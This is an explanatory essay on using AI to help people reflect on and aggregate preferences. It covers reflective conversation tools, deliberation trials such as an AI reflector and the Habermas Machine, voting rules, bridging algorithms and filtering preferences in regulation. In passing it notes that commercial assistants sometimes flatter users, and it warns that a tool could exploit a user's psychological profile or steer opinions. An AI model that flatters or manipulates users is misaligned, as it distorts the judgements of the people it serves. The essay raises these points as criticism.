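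Like an AI's questions, the questions people choose for themselves when thinking alone are a biased selection. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that human reasoning evolved mostly for arguing with others. If that theory is right, people thinking alone will tend to collect reasons for what they already believe. An assistant could improve on that even with an imperfect set of questions.

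The objection is therefore a reason to check the questions, and Koralus's standard suggests a way to do so. An assistant could put both sets of questions to the insurance buyer and tell her if her answer changes, as it could with two presentations of the same facts. Developers could also publish the instructions that determine what their systems ask, so that outsiders can look for a slant that no single user could see.

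### What happens in a reflective conversation

Forethought sketches such a tool, called *reflection scaffolding*. A user might, for example, be deciding whether to take a job in another city. She and the system first agree on what support she wants. The system then builds what Forethought calls a psychological map of her from sources such as journals, voice notes and her calendar, and it may use video to detect how she reacts to a topic. She does most of the talking, while the system works mostly in the background and occasionally repeats something she said, asks a question or challenges a claim that looks wrong.

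One of the system's aims is to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. It can also suggest an experiment, such as a week in the new city, and check in with her afterwards. This may be the most useful part of the sketch, because a week there could teach her things that more questions would not. If she seems to be in a mental health crisis, the system should refer her to an expert.

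The psychological map is the main concern. A record of what upsets someone and what she avoids admitting would help a coach ask good questions, but it would be just as useful to a salesman. Forethought would encrypt the map and store it on the user's own device. This would keep other people from reading it, but the developer could still write software that uses it against her. Forethought also expects some of the people who would benefit most to be the least willing to try such a tool, and it is particularly concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

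Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built and tested a narrower system. It uses conversation to teach an AI agent what one particular person means by a value such as respect:

1. The system sorts examples of the agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical example from each. She says whether it is respectful and explains why.
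2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and lists others she could consider. She explains why each one does or doesn't matter to her. If this changes her view, she returns to the first step.
3. For each new example, the model estimates the probability *p*<sub>1</sub> that it is respectful by her standards and the probability *p*<sub>0</sub> that it is not. It calculates its uncertainty as *U* = 1 − |*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>| and asks her about the example with the highest *U*. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9.
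4. The model then judges further behaviour on her behalf, using the whole conversation as its guide.

In the first study, 21 people watched a blue agent pick apples on a small grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. They judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully. One participant considered only whether it stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven features. Some participants considered the order of its actions, such as whether it collected garbage before apples. In the second study, 9 people decided whom a driverless car should endanger when it could not avoid hurting someone.

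After the conversation, each participant judged 50 new cases, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted a sample of those judgements. They compared the system with a version that was given a person's judgements and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful agent, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
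| Driverless car, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

Guessing would score 50 percent in the first study, so even the better system was often wrong, but it learned from very few examples. A simple neural network needed 30 of a participant's own judgements to reach 59 percent on the respect task, while the reflective system used four. On the driverless car task, where participants agreed more, the network reached 79 percent with 30 examples and clearly beat the conversational approach. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so a current model would probably do better on both tasks.

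These results show that the conversation gave the system useful information about people, but they are much weaker evidence that it improved what people wanted. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, entered the loop that Blair and colleagues designed for constructing preferences. In interviews, five people in the first study described how the suggested features had made them rethink what respect meant. But everyone judged the 50 cases after the conversation. If a participant adopted a feature the system suggested, the system's predictions would improve because it had changed her, which is the problem Villiger noticed with film recommendations. To separate learning about participants from changing them, the researchers would have needed some participants to judge the cases without having had the conversation.

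### A trial with 1,173 people

Li and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and MIT, did include such comparison groups. They assigned each American participant one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, study or volunteer, or letting police use live facial recognition in public places. Everyone read a short factual summary and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to an *AI reflector*, a system that prompts people to examine their own views without arguing for a side. Others wrote about their view, guided by the same questions but without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video.

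Participants then rated the policy again and discussed it by text for ten minutes in groups of three, without AI. Everyone in a group had spent the seven minutes the same way. In all, 1,173 people in 391 groups completed the study.

The reflector was Gemma 4, Google's openly available model, with detailed instructions to help users state their view and main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might think. It could ask how a policy would work step by step or mention one competing consideration, but it could not raise a series of objections, because that might make people defensive. It was also told not to praise, criticise, advocate or try to make the user less extreme, and to keep replies to two or three sentences. In the original proposal for AI reflectors, which comes from democratic theory, the system would also summarise a group's views,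 but Li and colleagues tested only the questioning.

Researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a measure designed for political debate. Participants score higher when they give reasons, respect opposing arguments and look for agreement. A message such as "I'm against it" scores poorly. One high-scoring participant acknowledged that facial recognition has advantages, then argued that searches with a warrant after a crime would serve the same purpose without constant surveillance.

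Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary from one group to another. Of the reflector groups, 61.8 percent scored above the median video group, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the reflector made no difference. The gain is modest, but it took only seven minutes. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement over the video.

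The gain over the video was larger, at 0.38, in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. The 88 groups without opposing views showed no gain, perhaps because they had less to argue about. But with only about 30 of these groups in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

The same Gemma model that acted as the reflector also did the scoring. If it gives higher scores to the kind of argument it encourages, the scores could rise without people noticing any improvement in the discussion. Li and colleagues report high reliability after comparing its scores with those of another Google model and having people check 108 messages. These checks reduce the concern, though a larger sample scored entirely by people would be more convincing.

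The trial also measured how much people's opinions moved:

| | AI reflector | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against during the seven minutes | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change during the seven minutes, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

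Some of this movement was noise, since 17.4 percent of people changed their rating after a video unrelated to the policy. The reflector therefore probably caused about 13 in 100 people to change theirs. The group discussion then changed the video watchers' ratings more than the reflector users' ratings, and by the end total change was about the same in all three conditions. The reflector seems to have brought forward changes of mind that discussion would have produced anyway.

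Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the reflector did not systematically steer people. The average direction of change also did not differ between conditions, which supports their interpretation. But people gave their final ratings after ten minutes of argument with two others, which could have cancelled out a push in one direction. Someone who reflects alone before buying insurance has no such discussion afterwards. The trial also used only one set of instructions, so we can't tell whether other questions that sound equally neutral would have led people to different views. Li and colleagues warn that a carefully designed "neutral" AI could still influence public opinion by accident, and they call for open instructions and further audits.

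Writing alone made views slightly more extreme than the video did (*d* = 0.14), as the theory about solitary reasoning would predict. It also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the policy. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The reflector did not lower those ratings, even though its instructions encouraged the same kind of explanation. Writing alone may therefore have been better at helping people discover what they didn't know.

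Before the discussion, reflector users reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than the writers did, and a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons. Most differences faded after the discussion. These results are exploratory. With six survey questions and three comparisons for each, about one difference would look significant by chance, and the finding that writing made views more extreme only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

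Better discussion also doesn't prove that anyone ended up with a better preference. Opinions within groups moved closer together after the discussion, but group members can give careful reasons, treat one another with respect and still agree on a policy that will fail by their own standards. Li and colleagues did not test whether participants had corrected factual errors or whether they still held their new opinions a month later. A trial with insurance buyers could test both, using a year's bills to check who had misjudged the costs.

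### What developers say they want

Li and colleagues stress that their reflector is not typical of commercial assistants, which companies build to answer questions and which sometimes flatter users. Whether ordinary users get help with reflection therefore depends largely on what developers aim for. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, which it also uses to train them. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that AI should help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse, including about ethics".

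To support this aim, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. This is partly because a model that talks to very many people could make their opinions more alike in a way that no single adviser could.

However, the document says Claude should do more than ask questions. Claude should speak frankly and give its opinion where relevant, though not by default on contested political topics. The document also counts needless clarifying questions during simple tasks as a fault. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn how to write it. This seems right, because an assistant shouldn't question every small decision.

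The word "would" is difficult because Claude has to estimate, during a conversation, what kind of reflection the user would approve of, and she may never have thought about it. Carlsmith's 2021 doubts about idealisation apply here too, and the constitution doesn't claim to resolve them. It says that helping people reflect may sometimes conflict with more straightforward help, and it leaves Claude to balance the two. It also says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the stated ideals, so the document is evidence of what Anthropic intends, not of what users receive.

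In the insurance case, the constitution seems to favour a middle course in which Claude does the calculation the buyer asked for and mentions that plan B doesn't cover her doctor, since she would presumably want to know. Claude would discuss how much the doctor matters to her if she wanted to, but would leave the choice to her.

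## From considered individual views to a collective judgement

The insurance buyer can choose for herself because the plan affects only her. Suppose instead that she is one of seven employees at a firm, and the owner will buy one plan for all of them. Even if each employee has thought carefully about premiums, deductibles and doctors, the owner can't learn what the group wants just by collecting seven answers.

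People change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. A colleague might mention that his daughter sees a specialist plan A doesn't cover. The other six could not have learned this by thinking harder about their own needs, and some of them may now prefer a different plan.

The group's decision also depends on its *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters that fits the firm if the owner is also considering a third plan, C:

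| Employees | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If each person votes for one plan, A wins with four votes. Under the Borda count, a plan gets two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. A then scores 8, B scores 9 and C scores 4, so B wins. Both rules are reasonable. The first follows the majority, and the second gives some weight to the three people who like A least. With other preferences, majority voting can produce a cycle like the stamp collector's, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More reflection wouldn't necessarily help, because this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

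### Polling people after they have deliberated

An ordinary poll records stated preferences, often on subjects that people have barely considered. The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out what they would say after considering them properly:

1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population and survey its members.
2. Participants read briefing materials that present the competing arguments.
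3. They discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to experts.
4. They answer the same survey again.

Organisers often also survey a control group twice, without deliberation in between, to check that the news or the survey itself did not cause the change. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries.

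Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. The participants hold these considered preferences, but the claim about the public is hypothetical. Most citizens never attend, so a government that follows the result may be acting on a view that most voters don't hold. The poll also depends on its organisers, who write the options and the briefing.

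In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In deliberation they were open to those riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries preferred agents that ask users about their culture over agents that infer it from location or language. Conditional answers like these are more useful to a designer than a yes or no. However, Meta and five other companies with an interest in AI agents took part in the project, so it was important that outside organisations checked the briefing for balance.

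A month earlier, the same laboratory ran a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even in a random sample of 52, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the Colorado results are only a rough guide to what the state's residents would think.

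Deliberative polls don't show how much of the change comes from talking. The philosopher Robert Goodin uses the phrase "deliberation within" for the private part of the process, in which a person imagines other people's positions and weighs their reasons. In 2003, Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported that members of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental dispute changed their attitudes more while learning about the issue than during the formal discussion that followed. One small jury is weak evidence, and jurors who listen to the same witnesses together aren't really thinking alone. But in Li and colleagues' trial, people who used the AI reflector also made more of their changes before they met their group.

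If much of the benefit of a deliberative poll comes from private thinking, AI could give many more people some of that benefit at low cost. It would work less well when only another participant knows the important fact, as with the daughter's specialist, because that participant has to tell the others.

### Looking for agreement across camps

*Polis*, an online platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014, lets participants write the options themselves. Taiwan used it to gather public views on how to regulate Uber. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works:

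1. Participants post short opinions on a topic and vote on other people's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
2. The software stores the votes in a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
3. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces each person's votes to a few numbers that capture the main differences between people.
4. The software groups people with similar numbers into camps.
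5. It then looks for statements that are typical of one camp and for statements that people in every camp tend to support.

Most of the matrix is empty, because few people vote on every statement. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a formula to estimate missing votes. It predicts how helpful user *u* will find note *n* as

*v*<sub>un</sub> = *m* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub>

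Here *m* is a constant for all votes and *i*<sub>u</sub> reflects how generous the user generally is. The last term measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. If *f*<sub>n</sub> is 0.5, a user at +1 will rate the note half a point higher for that reason, and a user at −1 half a point lower. The system judges the note by *i*<sub>n</sub>, the approval that remains after accounting for these effects, so a note that one side likes and the other dislikes scores badly.

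This approach, called *bridging*, can find proposals that a divided public has overlooked, but it can also mislead. Revel and Pénigaud imagine one statement that 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve, and another that 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve. The second counts as the better bridge because its lowest approval in either party is 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first. But if the parties are the same size, the first has 45 percent support overall and the second has 32.5 percent, and most people in both parties don't approve of the second. Revel and Pénigaud also report a concern that the Community Notes method may split users into opposing camps even when their votes contain no such split.

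Polis also does little to make people think again. Participants see other opinions as they vote, but they are not asked to explain or reconsider their own.

### Drafting a statement for the group

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to write a statement on a group's behalf. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they describe as proposing that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

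1. About five people each write a short paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that always chooses an option if a majority prefers it to every other. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
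5. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement, and the system goes through the process again to produce a revised one.

The Schulze method also prevents several similar drafts from splitting the vote. At the seven-person firm, it would choose plan A, because four employees prefer A to each of the other plans. The Borda count would choose a different plan, so the Habermas Machine's use of the Schulze method builds in a judgement about which plan should win.

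The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, although they had some training and could earn a bonus for winning. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

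The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. People might favour a statement simply because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system wrote some of the statements without using them. Participants still ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

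Deliberation also left groups less divided. In the first set, the share of cases in which all members supported the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that the increase came from the mediated process rather than from reading opinions alone. The mediator may not have to be an AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

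Tessler and colleagues then worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who resembled the British population. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
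| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, a minority became a bare majority, so a government acting on the second figure might adopt a different policy. But the second figure may not be better. The assembly had no expert testimony and the system can't check facts, so people may have converged on a view that rests on a shared mistake. The researchers also tested whether slanted statements had pushed people towards one side. They found no significant link, but their estimate was in that direction, so the test doesn't rule out a small effect.

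The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss what would have to change before a government could use such a system. For example, a model might misread people who write in non-standard English, so they suggest showing participants its predictions of their rankings and letting them correct the errors. They also warn that seeking a statement acceptable to a very large group could produce short, bland results, and propose working upwards from small groups instead. A thousand residents could form a hundred tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at each level, which would be much easier than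 checking a single summary of a thousand opinions. This remains a proposal, and the only replication the follow-up describes is the team's own British assembly.

### Asking which values are wiser

Two people may oppose the same policy for unrelated reasons, and a group statement may leave those reasons out. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman therefore tried to combine the values behind people's opinions. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), they describe a language model that interviews people about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as a question about abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to in a good response and turns their answers into a short description of a value.

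Participants then consider a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. The *moral graph* records their judgements. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another when enough participants think the second is wiser in that situation. A value that only a few people mentioned at first can rank highest if those who started with other values judge it wiser.

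The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 percent felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. On abortion, the values of women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest. This is encouraging, because experience seems to have counted without anyone deciding in advance whose experience mattered. But people can feel well represented by a process that influenced them, and a change from one value to another may look wise partly because of how it was described. The arrows could also form a circle, just as majority votes can, and then no value would be wisest.

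*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a wider programme for AI systems and the institutions around them. It argues for *thick models of value*, which represent what people care about together with the reasons and relationships behind it. Suppose one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts because open argument helps people find the truth, while another ranks removal higher because it puts human dignity and safety first. Preference data leave out these reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already objected. If a model recorded them, the groups could respond to each other's reasons and perhaps find a policy that protects both values. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises plain written lists of principles because they don't specify what a value is or how values relate to one another.

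They want these models to distinguish lasting values from passing fads and addictions, and moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary change. This requires a standard for what counts as a value. They suggest including what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. That would exclude many addictions, but like the Socratic assistant's check against common sense, it favours what most people already believe. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

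### A summary that guides a decision without making it

All these methods produce something that a government could present as the will of the people. Revel and Pénigaud argue that this will is *indeterminate*, meaning it has no definite content apart from the procedure used to find it. Part of their reasoning is that fair rules can choose different winners, as two did with the firm's three plans. The setting also affects what people express. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure and a public one makes them answerable to others, so the same people may vote differently in each, and neither result is obviously the real one.

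They conclude that the most anyone can offer is a *reasonable representation*, which responds to real changes in opinion and helps citizens understand themselves, but can be wrong. They assess methods by two criteria:

- Under the *mirror criterion*, citizens must be able to recognise themselves in the result.
- Under the *reflective criterion*, people should think about what they want in light of other people's conflicting values before anyone summarises their views.

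In their assessment, ordinary polls and Polis meet only the first, while deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine meet both. They propose the AI reflector, whose summary would cover where people agree, where their views can't be reconciled and why. If the system wrote the summary without predicting anyone's vote, it could preserve more of what people said, but it would be harder to trace how any one person's opinion affected the result.

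The paper also compares its proposed online system with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people meet for weeks or months and make recommendations. Only about 8 to 13 percent of the people invited to an assembly usually accept, so an online system could include many more. The advantage of assemblies is that their members become a group that takes responsibility for its proposals, unlike people whose opinions merely appear in the same summary.

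Revel and Pénigaud want governments to treat these summaries as non-binding guidance. Since voting is imperfect too, they consider why a sufficiently good AI system shouldn't replace it. Their main answer is that everyone can see how votes are counted and that each counts once, but nobody can see how a language model weighs a thousand paragraphs. People can't give informed consent to a rule they don't understand. They also can't hold the model responsible for a bad decision, as they can an elected official. And if they think the model is wiser than they are, they may stop challenging it.

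That the collective will is indeterminate doesn't establish this conclusion by itself, since the same is true in elections, which do bind people. The argument about transparency is stronger, and it also shows where the limit should lie. If an AI system drafts three proposals and citizens choose between them in an ordinary vote, they can see how the decision was made, so the vote could reasonably be binding if they could also add their own proposals. Otherwise, whoever controlled the drafting would control much of the outcome.

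A summary without legal force can still do harm. Revel and Pénigaud warn that politicians could use one to justify a decision they had already made. A government could also commission several summaries and publish only the one it liked. To prevent this, it should announce the method and the questions beforehand and publish the results whatever they are.

### Whether seeking consensus hides disagreement

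The seven employees might all endorse the statement "We want an affordable plan that looks after those who need the most care," but the owner would still not know which plan to buy. Critics of the Habermas Machine worry that it favors vague statements like this one, because its designers trained it to write statements that people endorse.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the nature of machine-generated agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that Volpe reads Habermas as never having said that people should deliberate to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants write and rate opinions in private and never meet. Participants did not set the agenda either, because a language model proposed the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.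 Palomo Hernández concludes that this leaves people with a secondary role in their own deliberation.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe the range of opinion, and people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. Their data also suggest that the statements didn't lose minority views. The minority made up 29 percent of group members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Taking part privately also prevents anyone from dominating the conversation, and people may be franker when the others aren't watching.

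These replies rebut the charge that the system simply sides with the majority. But the same experiments show that people can endorse a statement without agreeing on a policy. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Yet in about 61 percent of cases in the first set of groups, members still did not all support the same side. Some of those statements may have described the remaining disagreement accurately, and others may have been too vague for anyone to reject. Endorsement ratings can't distinguish the two. A simple check is to ask each person who endorses a statement what decision follows from it. If the employees name different plans, the owner learns that the statement hides a disagreement.

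General-purpose language models give more reason for concern. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and tested how well 18 models summarised them. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views, and the order in which a model received the opinions affected the result. A specially trained model scored the summaries, but its scores correlated with human judgements at only about 0.48, so the exact size of the problem is uncertain. General-purpose models' scores matched human judgements even less closely, so an organiser can't rely on a chatbot to judge whether its own summary is fair.

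Replacing the participants with AI would probably make false consensus more likely. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying to others takes so much time. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents agreed more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. The agents could be checked against the task's correct answer. An official would have no such check on a question of values, and might not notice that the agreement was artificial.

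A better response is to produce several statements instead of one. Polis already shows groups with different opinions as well as what they agree on. *Generative social choice*, a method that Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces several statements and allocates them in proportion to support. If 100 people get five statements, any 20 who share a sufficiently similar view should have one that represents them, whether or not the majority agrees with it. This guarantee depends on the language model predicting people's ratings correctly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly calls for methods that represent different perspectives without turning them into a false consensus, and for tests that measure the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction.

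There is still a case for looking for agreement, because the firm has to buy one plan and people who have found what they share may accept a decision they would not have chosen. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), Revel and Pénigaud say that democracy needs both adversarial and unitary methods, and that the adversarial kind currently dominates. The owner could publish what the seven employees agree on, then the reasons on each side of their remaining dispute over the specialist and the premium, and only then hold a vote under a rule the employees had accepted in advance.

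## Refining preferences in regulatory decisions

Unlike the seven employees, who can settle their dispute with a vote, an agency that limits pollution for a whole country can't put every limit to a vote. Its officials have to work out what people want from much weaker evidence.

*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) uses the American Clean Air Act to show how much a law can leave open. Congress set the broad goals of reducing pollution and improving public health, and left the details to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its officials must decide how much economic cost a given improvement in health is worth. Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill at each level of pollution, but those estimates don't settle the trade-off, just as no further fact could settle whether the insurance buyer's doctor was worth 2,200 dollars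 a year to her. Unlike her, the officials make the trade-off for millions of people who disagree about it. A government could require car sellers to offer choice engines and let each buyer decide for herself, but neighbours can't each choose their own air quality, because they breathe the same air.

Regulation is therefore a good test of whether refining preferences can improve public decisions, and the existing process has obvious faults. Hofweber and colleagues point out that officials usually weigh these values out of public view, and that their reasons are often hard to recover later. When the facts or society's values change, an agency has to redo much of the work. Organised industries can also make themselves heard more easily than people in places like "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted part of Louisiana.

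### What cost-benefit analysis counts

Agencies commonly judge a rule by cost-benefit analysis. They estimate what people would be willing to pay for its benefits, add up the amounts and compare the total with the cost. Suppose 10,000 people live near a factory, and a filter for its chimney would cost 600,000 dollars a year. If each resident would pay 40 dollars a year for the cleaner air, the benefit comes to 400,000 dollars and the filter fails the test. (These figures are illustrative.)

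The traditional defence of this method, according to Adler and Posner (1999), in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, is that it aggregates "unweighted and unrestricted preferences". In other words, it takes the 40 dollars as given. Adler and Posner want to keep the method but correct what goes into it. In *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted* (2000), they call a preference distorted if satisfying it doesn't make the person better off, and they propose several corrections:

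- *Missing information.* Suppose the residents think the filter would lower each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100,000. If they would pay in proportion to the risk, their informed preference is worth 80 dollars each. The benefit rises to 800,000 dollars and the filter passes.
- *Adaptive preferences*, which people form because they have few or poor options. Residents who have lived with the smoke for decades may offer little because they stopped hoping for anything better.
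- *Objectively bad preferences*, which an agency might discount.
- *Wealth.* Poor residents may offer 40 dollars because that is all they can spare, even though they would benefit as much as richer people who offer 200.

Adler and Posner say agencies already recognise these problems but deal with them case by case, and they want a more systematic approach. However, some corrections are harder to justify than others. Anyone can check the risk figure, but to correct an adaptive preference, an official has to imagine what the residents would want if they had lived somewhere cleaner, and nobody can observe that idealised preference.

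*Regulatory tool*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Adler and Posner for offering few specifics about their correction for wealth. This gap is serious because the filter passes if an agency multiplies the poor residents' 40 dollars by more than 1.5, so whoever chooses the multiplier decides the case.

Other critics reject the idea of correcting people. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* argues that we can only know people's preferences by observing what they freely choose. This objection has some force against an official who claims to know which sandwich someone would enjoy. It is weaker against a pollution rule, because people can't buy cleaner air individually, so there is no direct choice to observe. In *Back to Mill?*, Sunstein (2019) takes a middle position. He thinks regulators should generally respect adequately informed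 choices that affect only the chooser.

### Preferences that should not count

Some preferences rest on no factual mistake but still seem like bad reasons for a public decision. A person might want a factory's smoke to blow over a particular neighbourhood because he dislikes the people who live there. In *Laundering preferences* (1995, first published in 1986), Goodin argues that society should filter out such preferences before adding up what people want. The usual alternative is to count every preference and then protect the victims with rights. Goodin thinks philosophers resort to rights too early because they treat a preference as a bare ranking and never examine the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make much the same criticism of AI training.

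In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A majority despises a small minority so much that just knowing the minority is there upsets them. Suppose that expelling the minority would reduce each of its members' well-being by 500 units and each prejudiced person's distress by 1 unit. Simply adding up the gains and losses favours expulsion if the prejudiced outnumber the minority by more than 500 to 1.

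The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too fantastic to test a moral theory. Chang answers that there are ordinary cases too, such as whether dislike of foreigners should count in favour of a trade barrier. American courts already apply a filter of this kind. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not take a child away from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. Other people's prejudice might have made the child's life harder, but the Court held that the law could not give effect to private biases.

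Philosophers disagree about how much to filter. Harsanyi's original filter keeps people's sympathy for others but removes their malice, along with what he calls their moral preferences. He thinks our obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi still counts a malicious person as a member of the moral community, but excludes that person's hostile preferences.

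Ronald Dworkin's filter removes much more. He separates *personal preferences*, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external preferences*, about what other people should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Otherwise, he argues, people's chances depend partly on how much others like them, which he calls a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring someone's external preferences is *under*counting and denies that person equal respect. Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's wider filter, even though it removes altruistic preferences too.

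Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but he still accepts the filter for external preferences. He argues that if a method is meant to give everyone equal concern, there is no reason for it to count preferences that deny some people equal concern. He makes an exception for what people do with their own lives. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their moral beliefs, officials should count that enjoyment. A planner who followed Dworkin strictly would treat the recycling as a distortion and try to reduce it.

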